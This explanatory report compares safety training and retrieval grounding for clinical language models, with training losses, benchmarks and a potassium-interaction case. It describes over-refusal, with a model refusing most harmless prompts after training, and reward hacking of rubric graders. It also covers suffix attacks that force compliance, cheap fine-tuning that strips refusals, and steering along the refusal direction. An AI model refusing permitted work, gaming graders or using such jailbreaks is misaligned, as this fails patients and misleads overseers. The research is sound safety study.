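# Safety training and retrieval grounding in clinical language models

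## What can go wrong in a clinical answer, and where each method acts

A clinical language model is a language model that people use to answer health questions, draft clinical text or support decisions about patients. It may be a general system such as GPT-4, or a smaller model that a hospital or university has trained further on medical text. Developers have two main ways to make its answers safer. In safety training, they train the model further before anyone uses it, on examples of safe behaviour such as refusing a harmful request or telling a patient with an emergency to go to hospital. Retrieval grounding, which most papers call retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, leaves the model unchanged. For each question, a search program finds passages in a collection of documents, and the model answers from those passages and cites them.

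A hospital whose language model already has either safety training or retrieval grounding must decide whether it still needs the other, and the research it could consult is young and mostly weak. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) found 35 studies, all published since 2024, that had adapted a language model to clinical work by further training, retrieval or both. Twenty-two were benchmark tests, and only four were prospective, all early proofs of concept. The reviewers judged 25 of the 35 to be at high risk of bias and just one to be at low risk. Many of the results also concern accuracy, such as how often a model names the right diagnosis, which is only part of safety.

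### Weights, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The computation depends on numbers called weights. The models that Patel and colleagues reviewed had between about 110 million and 235 billion of them. A training program sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with example text and adjusting the weights slightly to make the example more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever the model has learned about pharmacology is spread across the weights, so a clinician can't look up the entry for a drug and correct it.

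Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a narrower set of examples, starting from a model that already works. Medical fine-tuning uses medical text or tasks to add knowledge or skill and has no safety goal of its own, while safety training uses examples chosen to make the model's behaviour safer. After either kind, the model uses the same weights for every patient until the developer trains it again, so they don't reflect a drug warning issued in the meantime.

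Retrieval adds to the prompt, which is the text the model receives when it is used. The prompt already contains the question, some standing instructions and perhaps part of the patient's record, and the search program adds passages from the corpus (the document collection). A hospital can put its own protocols in the corpus and replace an old guideline with a new one in an afternoon, without changing the model.

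A model with weights θ gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability p(*y* | *x*; θ). Training replaces θ with new weights θ′. Retrieval keeps θ and adds documents *d* to the prompt, which gives p(*y* | *x*, *d*; θ). A developer can do both. Even with both, the model has facts about the patient only if someone includes them in *x* or connects the search to the patient's record.

### Five kinds of unsafe answer

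The most familiar failure is a false medical statement, such as a wrong dose, an invented side effect, or a recommendation for a treatment that guidelines dropped two years ago. Researchers usually call a statement a hallucination when neither the supplied evidence nor established fact supports it, although their exact definitions differ.

An answer can also have all its biomedical facts right and still endanger the patient by proposing something that their condition rules out. This is the central problem in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026). One of the paper's examples is advice that worsens hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood.

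Compliance with a harmful request is a different kind of failure, because a correct and well-referenced reply is more dangerous than a muddled one. Examples of such requests include asking which common medicines are deadliest in combination, or how to alter a prescription for opioids.

A system can also fail by answering when it should have stopped or redirected the conversation. Suppose a man describes crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm and asks which antacid to take. Even accurate advice on antacids fails him, because he needs an ambulance. Similarly, a tool built to summarise discharge letters might receive a question about a child's chemotherapy and answer with a dose. The opposite mistake, over-refusal, is declining a question that the system could have answered safely. Over-refusal also harms people, so a model that refuses more often is not necessarily safer.

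The last kind is a claim that the reader cannot trace to evidence. It may well be true, but a doctor with four minutes per patient cannot tell from the answer alone, and must either trust it or do the research again.

A single bad answer can belong to three of these kinds at once. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a method that removes one kind may leave another just as common.

### An answer that is correct, cited and unsafe

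Suppose an older woman with an uncomplicated bladder infection takes an ACE inhibitor, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, and her last blood test showed raised potassium. Her doctor asks a clinical language model with retrieval what to prescribe. The model replies that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for three days is a first-line treatment, and cites a guideline.

The reply is accurate. The American Urological Association's summary of its guideline on recurrent urinary infections in women lists the drug as first-line therapy alongside nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin, with the choice depending on local resistance patterns. The review *Urinary Tract Infections* gives the same three drugs for uncomplicated cystitis, and the three-day course. *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections* compares guidelines and reports that European and British ones are more cautious, reserving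 trimethoprim, with or without sulfamethoxazole, for places where the risk of resistance is low. Where that risk is low, a doctor who opened the citation would find the claim supported.

Trimethoprim and ACE inhibitors both hinder the kidneys' removal of excess potassium from the blood, as the drug-safety guide Worst Pills, Best Pills explains, and severe hyperkalaemia can develop within four or five days of starting the antibiotic. Too much potassium can cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances. The American label for one brand of the drug, Sun Pharmaceutical Industries' *BACTRIM™ sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim DS (double strength) tablets and tablets USP* (2024), lists ACE inhibitors with the instruction "Avoid concurrent use". It also warns that even recommended doses may cause hyperkalaemia in patients who have an underlying disorder of potassium metabolism or take other drugs that raise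 potassium, and it calls for close monitoring of their potassium. The woman in the example takes such a drug, and her potassium is already high before she starts the antibiotic.

The danger is modest for most older patients. Crellin, Mansfield and colleagues (2018), in *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes*, followed 422,514 treated urinary infections in British patients aged 65 and over. They studied trimethoprim alone, not the combination. The odds of hyperkalaemia within 14 days were 2.27 times as high after trimethoprim as after amoxicillin (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.45). That meant one or two extra cases per 1,000 infections, including among patients on ACE inhibitors and related drugs. Among patients who took such a drug together with spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium, there were 18 extra cases per 1,000.

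The reported relative risks are higher for the combination drug. Worst Pills, Best Pills cites Canadian research from 2011 in which patients over 65 on an ACE inhibitor or a related drug had a nearly sevenfold risk of hospital admission for hyperkalaemia when they also took the combination. The evidence on deaths conflicts. The hospital study *Incidence of Co-Trimoxazole-Induced Hyperkalemia in a Tertiary Care Hospital* cites earlier work by Fralick and colleagues, who found more sudden deaths with the combination than with amoxicillin in patients on these blood-pressure drugs (odds ratio 1.38). Crellin and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths with trimethoprim alone and suggest that doctors in the earlier studies may have given the combination to patients with worse infections. All these figures are averages over large groups, and the woman in the example belongs to the minority for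 whom the label's warning exists.

The label also does not forbid the drug outright for her, though it does for patients taking the heart drug dofetilide. A doctor with a good reason could prescribe it and check her potassium every few days. The model's answer is unsafe because it contains no warning, monitoring advice or alternative.

A better answer requires more than replacing one drug with another. Szlachta-McGinn and Ackerman (2026) note in *Nitrofurantoin treatment and prophylaxis for recurrent urinary tract infections in women* that nitrofurantoin is also first-line under the American guidelines. In the British cohort, trimethoprim was the only antibiotic with higher odds of hyperkalaemia than amoxicillin. But British guidance excludes patients with poor kidney function from nitrofurantoin, and poor kidney function is a leading cause of raised potassium. The model would therefore need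 her kidney results, or would have to ask for them. Advising her to stop the ACE inhibitor would also carry a risk. In one British cohort described in *Drug-Induced Electrolyte Disturbances in Older Adults Presenting to the Emergency Department*, patients whose doctors stopped drugs of this class had worse survival. Current recommendations favour continuing these drugs and reviewing the patient's other medicines first.

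### Where each method could act

The table shows what each of the two methods could do about the five kinds of unsafe answer if the methods worked as their designers intend.

| Unsafe answer | Safety training | Retrieval grounding |
|---|---|---|
| False medical statement | Can make the model likelier to admit uncertainty; cannot supply facts newer than the training | Can put the correct, current fact in the prompt, if the corpus holds it and the search finds it |
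| True statement, dangerous for this patient | Can make the model likelier to check other drugs and blood results before it recommends anything | Can supply the relevant warning; the model must still connect it with the patient |
| Compliance with a harmful request | Acts directly, by making refusal likelier | Little effect; may even supply the harmful detail |
| Missed emergency, or question outside the system's purpose | Acts directly, by making escalation or a polite refusal likelier | Can supply a triage protocol, if the search treats the message as urgent |
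| Claim the reader cannot trace | Can make the model likelier to cite what it has; cannot create a source | Acts directly, by supplying passages that the reader can open |

Training seems to work best where the fault is in the model's behaviour, and retrieval where a fact or source is missing. The potassium case falls between the two, because a safe answer requires a fact (the interaction), a habit (checking the patient's other drugs) and a blood result, which must already be in the prompt.

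Retrieval can miss the relevant passage even when the corpus contains the right document. The label for the liquid form of the same antibiotic, FDA's *BACTRIM™ sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim PEDIATRIC SUSPENSION*, lists seven contraindications, and raised potassium is not among them. The potassium warning comes several pages later, under precautions. A search that returned only the contraindications would give the model official text without that warning, which could make the drug seem safer than it is. A search for "first-line treatment of bladder infection" might not return the label at all.

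Training is also limited, because a model trained to check for interactions can check only against what is in its weights and the prompt. Abdullah and colleagues argue that neither retrieval nor medical fine-tuning directly enforces consistency with the patient's physiology. They are recommending their own training method, which they tested on invented scenarios, but their description of the mechanism seems right, since a passage in the prompt makes a safe answer possible without guaranteeing it. They also note that a second program checking the answer would have the same incomplete information about the patient as the model, so it would tend to miss the same things.

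### Replacing a method, and checking an answer

Two methods are substitutes if using one removes the benefit of adding the other, and complements if each still reduces errors that the other leaves. In a hypothetical test, 20 of 100 answers are unsafe when a model has neither method, and 10 are unsafe with either training or retrieval alone. If using both also leaves 10 unsafe answers, the methods are substitutes on this test, and a hospital could choose the cheaper one. If using both leaves 4, they are complements. Using both could even leave 13, because long retrieved passages might disrupt behaviour learned in training.

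Only a test with both methods in place can show whether they remove the same errors. If each method alone halves the total, both may have removed the same errors, or one may have removed false statements while the other stopped the model from answering harmful requests. A single average for each method cannot distinguish these cases. Training may also replace retrieval for one kind of error but be much less effective than retrieval for another.

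All of that concerns prevention. Oversight is the ability of a clinician, an institution or a regulator to detect, correct or stop unsafe output, and a method can improve prevention without improving oversight. Suppose safety training leads the model to recommend nitrofurantoin to the woman with raised potassium, after a check of her kidney function, but without a source or a reason. The advice is good, but her doctor cannot see what it is based on. In the earlier example, retrieval provided a source that anyone could open, but the advice could hurt her. The citation would not have exposed the error, because the guideline does list the drug. To catch it, the doctor would have had to think of the blood test and the label.

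Which system is safer therefore depends partly on the reader. Suppose one system gives 4 unsafe answers in 100, with citations that let clinicians catch three of them, and another gives 2 that nobody can catch. The first system is safer because only one of its unsafe answers reaches patients. But if busy clinicians open only one citation in twenty, they miss nearly all of the first system's errors, and the second system is safer.

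Institutions and regulators, unlike the doctor at the bedside, may want to know what went wrong across a thousand answers last month and whether last week's correction worked. A retrieval corpus helps because people can read it, date it and remove a bad document, which they cannot do with a model's weights. But retrieval also adds parts that can fail. Abdullah and colleagues observe that in a system with a search step, an outside drug database and an automatic checker, a wrong answer may come from the model's reasoning, a badly formed query, an outdated response or a gap in the database. Finding the cause requires a record of every step, which a list of citations under the answer does not provide.

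## How a model is trained to answer clinical questions safely

In safety training, the developer collects prompts, obtains good answers to them or judgments of the model's own answers, adjusts the weights, and tests the model on prompts not used in training. People or other models make choices at every step, and the model being trained can learn their mistakes.

### From prompts to new weights

The prompts determine which situations the training covers. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) used messages that patients had sent to Stanford clinics. Other researchers ask a language model to write the prompts, partly because real messages are private and few of them contain requests that a model should refuse. A good collection also includes harmless questions that look like harmful ones, because the model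 needs such examples to learn the difference. For example, a mother who asks how much paracetamol would endanger a toddler needs an answer.

Each prompt then needs a written answer or a judgment of the model's answers. For the woman with a bladder infection and raised potassium, a doctor could write a good reply that asks for her kidney results and warns about trimethoprim. Or the model could write two replies and the doctor could mark the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

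Many researchers save computing time during training with LoRA, a technique that keeps the model's original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones.

The developer sets some prompts aside for the final test. Savage and colleagues divided each of their datasets into four parts. They used two to train the model and watch its progress, a third to choose the best version, and the last to compare that version with the original. If they had chosen and tested the model on the same prompts, the final score would have been too high, because they would have picked the version that happened to do well on those prompts. The test prompts still came from the same source as the training prompts, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model would handle other kinds of messages.

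### The supervised fine-tuning loss

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the good answers. The program minimises a number called the loss:

L_SFT(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the good answer, and yₜ is the *t*-th word or piece of a word in that answer. p(yₜ | …) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that piece after reading the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Σₜ sums over the pieces, E averages over all the examples, and log is the natural logarithm. A piece that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly corrects the places where the model would have written something else.

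The loss is computed only on good answers, so training discourages a reply that recommends trimethoprim without a warning only by leaving such replies out of the examples.

### Learning from pairs

Preference optimisation trains the model on bad answers as well as good ones. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on those predictions, with a penalty, weighted by β, for straying far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues found that they could skip the second model. For any scoring rule, a known formula gives the language model that best balances score against penalty. Rearranging this formula gives an answer's score as β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the trained model's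 probability of producing the answer divided by the starting model's. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

That leaves the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

L_DPO(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x; θ) / p(y⁺ | x; θ₀)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x; θ) / p(y⁻ | x; θ₀)] ) ]

The better answer is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. θ is the weights being trained, and θ₀ is a frozen copy of them from before DPO began, usually after supervised fine-tuning. Each log-ratio is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The developer chooses β, a positive number, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and E is now the average over all the pairs.

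Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, θ equals θ₀, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Suppose that later in training the log-ratio is +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. The model is now about 2.7 times as likely as before to give the better answer, and about 37% as likely to give the worse one. The number inside σ is 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2, and σ(0.2) is about 0.550, so the loss has fallen to about 0.598.

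The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −3 also give a loss of 0.598, although the model has become less likely to give either answer. The loss doesn't determine what the model says instead, and it could give a third answer that no doctor has read. This is one reason to test a model's answers after training and not just its loss.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, using tasks in film-review sentiment, summarization and general conversation. None of the tasks were medical, but medical researchers soon adopted the method.

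Two variants of DPO need different data or fewer steps. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) uses individual answers marked acceptable or unacceptable, rather than pairs. Training makes acceptable answers more likely and unacceptable ones less likely, relative to the starting model. This suits a clinic that has collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no comparisons. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) uses pairs but needs no frozen copy of the model. It adds a penalty to the supervised loss on the better answer, and the penalty shrinks as the odds of the better answer, p/(1 − p), rise relative to those of the worse one. A developer can therefore combine supervised and preference training in one stage, whereas DPO usually takes two.

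### Teaching refusal with MedSafetyBench

Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *MedSafetyBench*, one of the first datasets for this kind of training in medicine. They defined a safe answer as one that is accurate and consistent with the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics, which cover matters such as honesty, confidentiality and access to care. They asked GPT-4 to write requests that violate each principle, for example a request for ways to pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery. Llama-2-7b-chat, a smaller model from Meta, refused to write any, so they used an attack program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the prompt. Each model wrote 900 requests. GPT-4 then wrote a short refusal with a reason for each request, and the researchers checked the requests and refusals and edited the poor ones. Twenty-five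 doctors each reviewed 25 requests and confirmed that they violated the principles.

Half of the 1,800 examples served as the test set. GPT-3.5 rated each model's replies from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Medical models averaged 1.90 to 2.98 on requests written by GPT-4 and 1.36 to 2.11 on those written by Llama, which contained less medical jargon. General chat models with safety training complied less. Medical training can make a model less safe, but the comparison does not show that it did so here, because developers had built the medical models on models without safety training.

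Han and colleagues used the other half to fine-tune three of the medical models. Compliance with harmful medical requests fell in all three, and their scores on four sets of medical exam questions held up. Training on 900 general safety examples, about crimes and violence, also reduced compliance with harmful medical requests, and training on medical examples reduced compliance with general harmful requests. The models evidently generalized beyond their training examples, though training on both kinds worked best.

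The experiment has a large gap. Every training example ends in a refusal and the main tests contain only requests that should be refused, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have got a perfect score. Han and colleagues call their measure strict and acknowledge that an answer that complies may still be safe. The requests also differ from most of what goes wrong in a clinic, because they are about fraud and cruelty rather than ordinary medical questions, such as how to treat a bladder infection.

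Later test sets are broader. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes PatientSafetyBench, whose 466 questions take the patient's perspective and cover topics including overconfident diagnosis and health misinformation. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) introduced tests of several kinds of safety and found that models had progressed more in accuracy than in safety. *CARES* (Chen et al., 2025) responds most directly to MedSafetyBench, with over 18,000 prompts, about a fifth of them harmless. It showed that refusals depended partly on wording, since many leading models complied with harmful requests after a slight rewording and refused safe questions that were phrased unusually.

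### What DPO adds on clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using two small open models. The table gives their scores. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and measure | Llama 3 8B: original / supervised / with DPO | Mistral 7B: original / supervised / with DPO |
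|---|---|---|
| Telling a urinary infection from white cells in the urine alone (F1) | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Open-ended medical exam questions (correct) | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |
| Summaries of discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |
| Sending a message to a physician or an assistant (F1) | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 or 0.58 / 0.66 |
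| Marking a message as urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |

(The abstract and the results section disagree on one figure for Mistral.)

Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, where a fixed rule gives the answer. On exam questions, summaries and the choice of who should reply, DPO brought further statistically significant gains for both models. Savage and colleagues suggest that training on good answers alone teaches a model to associate words, while contrasting them with worse ones teaches it subtler patterns. This is a guess that their study design cannot test, because the DPO models also had more training.

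Judging urgency is the task most relevant to safety, since a message wrongly marked as routine may wait for days. DPO improved Llama's performance on this task considerably but didn't improve Mistral's. One physician labeled the messages for both triage tasks, and the researchers excluded ambiguous messages, so the data lacked the hardest cases. The summary scores deserve less weight than the others because GPT-4 wrote the summaries used as good examples and then graded the results. A model could therefore score higher just by writing more like GPT-4.

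The experiment supports DPO as a way of improving skill on some clinical tasks. Nobody in it counted dangerous answers.

### Repeated training, with different judges

In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) propose a cycle that a hospital could use to keep correcting a model after deployment. They tested it on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from CARES. The test involved no patients or deployed models.

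In each cycle, the model answers several thousand prompts, and a language model acting as judge labels each answer as accepting the request, answering with caution, or refusing. A fixed table converts the labels into scores. Only acceptance earns a point for a harmless prompt, and only refusal does for a severely harmful one. For prompts in between, caution earns a full or half point. A round of KTO then trains the model using these scores. DPO needs pairs of answers, so the researchers have the original model write a second answer of the opposite quality, and they keep the pair if the judge agrees that it fits. DPO then continues training from the KTO version. The next cycle starts from whichever of the two versions does better on a measure weighted 60% toward the average safety score and 40% toward answering harmless prompts.

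After one cycle of DPO, Llama-8B's safety score on unseen prompts rose from 0.63 to 0.71, with GPT-4o-mini as the reference judge. Meditron-8B, a Llama model with extra medical training, improved much more, from 0.57 to 0.81, which is the 42% gain reported in the paper's abstract. But the share of harmless prompts that Meditron refused or answered with caution also rose, from 17% to 79%.

The gain looks even weaker compared with a program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message. Such a program would have a safety score of about 0.78, because about 78% of the prompts in CARES are harmful. Meditron had come to refuse nearly every message too. Over-refusal lowers the score so little because most of the prompts are harmful, whereas most questions to a real health assistant are presumably not.

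The main experiment examined who should judge a model's answers. Letting the model judge its own is cheapest, but how well this works depends on the model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 0.59 for Llama-3B but only 0.29 for Llama-8B, 0.35 for Meditron and 0.37 for Mistral-7B. Mistral rarely identified its own refusals, reporting them for 0 to 2% of harmless prompts when GPT-4o-mini found 14 to 22%. Llama-8B had the opposite problem, and by the third cycle it classed at least 70% of its answers to harmless prompts as refusals or cautions, against about 20% by GPT-4o-mini's count.

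Nghiem and colleagues then used two outside models to judge Meditron. One was the original Llama-3B, and the other was a copy trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini. For each judge, the table shows the version of Meditron it rated best over five cycles and GPT-4o-mini's scores for that version.

| Judge during training | Safety score | Harmless prompts refused or answered with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron itself | 0.82 | 53% |
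| Llama-3B | 0.69 | 19% |
| Llama-3B trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 46% |
| For comparison: refusing every prompt | about 0.78 | 100% |

Using an outside judge helped, but the better-trained judge did not help more. That judge had agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 86% of test answers, yet it measured a 9% refusal rate for the version of Meditron it selected, while GPT-4o-mini measured 46%. The judge seems to have become less accurate as training changed Meditron's style. GPT-4o-mini's ratings are also a substitute for human judgment. The researchers found good agreement between those ratings and their own labels on 200 answers, but this is stronger evidence for the ratings' reliability in the first training cycle than in the fifth.

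Nghiem and colleagues write that KTO generally did better than DPO, but in their appendix the DPO version won 23 of the 40 rounds. Each DPO version had already been trained with KTO, so the experiment can't show which method is better.

### Where the judgments come from, and how errors enter

In the experiments so far, preferences have come from physicians, exam answer keys, other models or fixed scoring tables. They can also come from a knowledge graph, which is a database of drugs, diseases and the relations between them. The training program treats each preference as correct, whatever its source.

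Under the DPO loss, a wrongly marked pair can affect the model much more than a correctly marked one. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair has a larger effect on the weights the more strongly the model's current preference contradicts the label. Suppose the model has learned from many pairs to prefer replies that mention potassium, so that the number inside σ is 3 for a correctly marked pair of this kind. The gradient for that pair is multiplied by σ(−3), about 0.05. If a tired doctor marks a similar pair the wrong way round, the multiplier is σ(3), about 0.95, which is twenty times as large. Scattered mistakes of this sort partly cancel out when most labels are right, but the model learns a mistake that the judge makes every time, because no other pair contradicts it.

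Rubrics are meant to make the judgment more explicit. A physician lists what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain or avoid and gives each item positive or negative points. The best-known collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations are realistic simulations that OpenAI produced with language models and with people who tried to make models fail. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, according to HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems* (2025). The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, including negative points, divided by the sum of all the positive points.

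A made-up rubric for the woman with raised potassium might give 5 points for recommending an antibiotic that guidelines support, 5 for asking about her kidneys and 8 for a warning about potassium, and subtract 8 for recommending trimethoprim without that warning. The reply that cites the guideline and stops there would score (5 − 8)/18, or −0.17. If the physicians had not thought of potassium, the rubric would contain only the first two criteria and the same reply would score 5/10, so a model trained on it would be rewarded for the dangerous answer.

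By 2026 several groups were using HealthBench for training as well as testing. The model writes answers, a second model grades them against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on 4,000 randomly chosen conversations and kept 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) used a more demanding test, HealthBench's hardest conversations, but ran each training set-up only once, so some of the differences it reports may be due to chance. *RubricsTree* (2026) trained only on behaviours on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as sending emergencies to hospital, which gives a cleaner signal but leaves out whatever doctors dispute. All three drew their test from the same collection as their training data, so a higher score may partly reflect a better fit to HealthBench's grading.

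*ClinAlign* (2026) provides the best evidence that physicians' input improves training. On the same 7,034 questions, models trained with rubrics that doctors had edited did better than models trained with the machine-written drafts. New rubrics based on general principles extracted from the doctors' edits worked about as well, and applying the principles to 16,872 more questions from real users brought broad further gains. If that holds up, a modest number of expert corrections could improve training on a much larger set of questions. The same principles also raised scores when the model consulted them while answering, without any additional training.

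Graders can reward the wrong thing even when the rubric is sound. A model may learn to score higher without giving better advice, for instance by mentioning everything a rubric might ask for. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied it in medical training. About 90% of the criteria in the paper's own rubrics reward including something, and 9% reward leaving something out. In HealthBench the shares are 76% and 23%, and the same patterns appeared in weaker form. Criteria that penalise bad content may therefore offer some protection, though the comparison doesn't show that they caused the difference.

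*HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, is closer to clinical practice than the original (reviewed in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). It consists of tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT for care consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases. Physicians still write the conversations, and OpenAI chose them partly because they were difficult for its own models, so the scores do not measure how often everyday answers are wrong.

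### Over-refusal, unfamiliar cases and new guidance

Over-refusal depends partly on a value judgment that developers make when they choose how to score a model. In the second cycle with the better-trained judge, Nghiem and colleagues chose between two versions of Meditron. By that judge's scores, the first had a safety score of 0.70 and refused 6% of harmless prompts, while the second had a safety score of 0.81 and refused 31%. The first version won with 60% of the weight on safety, but the second would have won with 80%. Nghiem and colleagues argue that the weight should depend on the use, because a triage assistant that keeps refusing loses patients' trust, whereas almost no unsafe compliance is acceptable in a tool that supports clinical decisions. A hospital that buys a finished model may never learn what weight its developers gave to safety.

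A model's performance on unfamiliar cases is harder to measure, since a test contains only what its makers thought of. The transfer between general and medical safety in MedSafetyBench suggests that training generalizes somewhat beyond its examples, but the results on reworded prompts in CARES suggest that this generalization is limited.

Retraining a small model when guidance changes takes little computing time. On a single graphics processor, Savage and colleagues' 1,000 steps of training on summaries took about 50 minutes with supervised fine-tuning and 160 with DPO. The rest of the work takes longer. If a guideline stops recommending trimethoprim, someone must find every training answer and rubric that favours it, have clinicians write replacements, and retrain the model. They must then repeat the safety tests, because all behaviours share the same weights and correcting one can disturb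 another.

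## Why medical fine-tuning alone does not make a model safer

A hospital may adapt a chat model to medicine after the model's developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Medical fine-tuning then changes the same weights that the developer's training adjusted. Even if every example in the medical data is accurate and harmless, the model can become more likely to comply with requests it used to refuse.

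### How harmless data weaken refusals

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give the answers in its training data, and an ordinary set of medical questions contains no examples of refusal. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model refuses 95% of the time when asked which common medicines are deadliest in combination. If that rate falls to 60% during training, the drop doesn't affect the loss, which is computed only on the medical examples. Training on those examples probably also lowers the rate, because the request resembles a pharmacology question, and making the model likelier to answer such questions directly is liable to make it likelier to answer this one.

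Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can make Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions of kinds that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. Fine-tuning on just ten deliberately harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Harmless data, such as the popular Alpaca collection of general instructions and answers, also weakened both models' safety, though less. They suggested that a model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less cautious.

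Researchers have since looked at what changes inside the model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on code generation, cites evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data.

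As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Chhabra and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is called the refusal direction, because adding it to the numbers for a harmless prompt can make the model refuse, and removing it from those for a harmful prompt can make the model comply. In the medical version, harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated along this direction. The signal along it was about a quarter weaker at the layer they studied, and almost all of the loss came from earlier layers. In this model, at least, medical fine-tuning weakened the refusal mechanism but did not erase it.

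The model's medical exam scores would not show such a change. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning in general, and adds that filtering harmful examples out of the data cannot prevent losses caused by examples that aren't overtly harmful.

### Fourteen medical models in control of a robot

A separate question is whether medical models are less safe in practice than similar general models. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated robot that helps in a hospital room. Each model received a description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and a list of 11 things the robot could do. It then received one instruction and could either reply with commands for the robot or refuse.

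The test had 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. One told the robot to ignore an emergency alarm, and another told it to give a patient medication labelled for someone else. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, which MedSafetyBench also uses. The models violated them in 54.4% of cases on average, with a range from 6.3% to 98.1%.

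Nakao and Takemoto paired each of the 14 medical models with its general counterpart. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 had lower rates than their counterparts, and the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

The average combines changes in opposite directions. The UltraMedical models had lower violation rates than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Fourteen pairs, several of them from the same developers, are too few to rule out a modest average effect in either direction, but they do show that a buyer can't infer a model's safety from its medical fine-tuning.

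Model size and age predicted safety better than medical fine-tuning did. Among 45 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, larger and newer ones complied less, and each factor mattered independently. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company may have to use open-weight models.

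These percentages shouldn't be applied to a medical chatbot. Nakao and Takemoto note that models may refuse less reliably when writing robot commands than when writing ordinary sentences. GPT models also wrote the instructions and judged the responses, and the researchers themselves checked only 45. Some of the instructions are debatable. One asks the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine, which a doctor might legitimately order. Most model families complied more with instructions about equipment and emergencies than with instructions to steal or break things, presumably because the equipment and emergency instructions sound like normal clinical work.

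### Accuracy on unfamiliar cases

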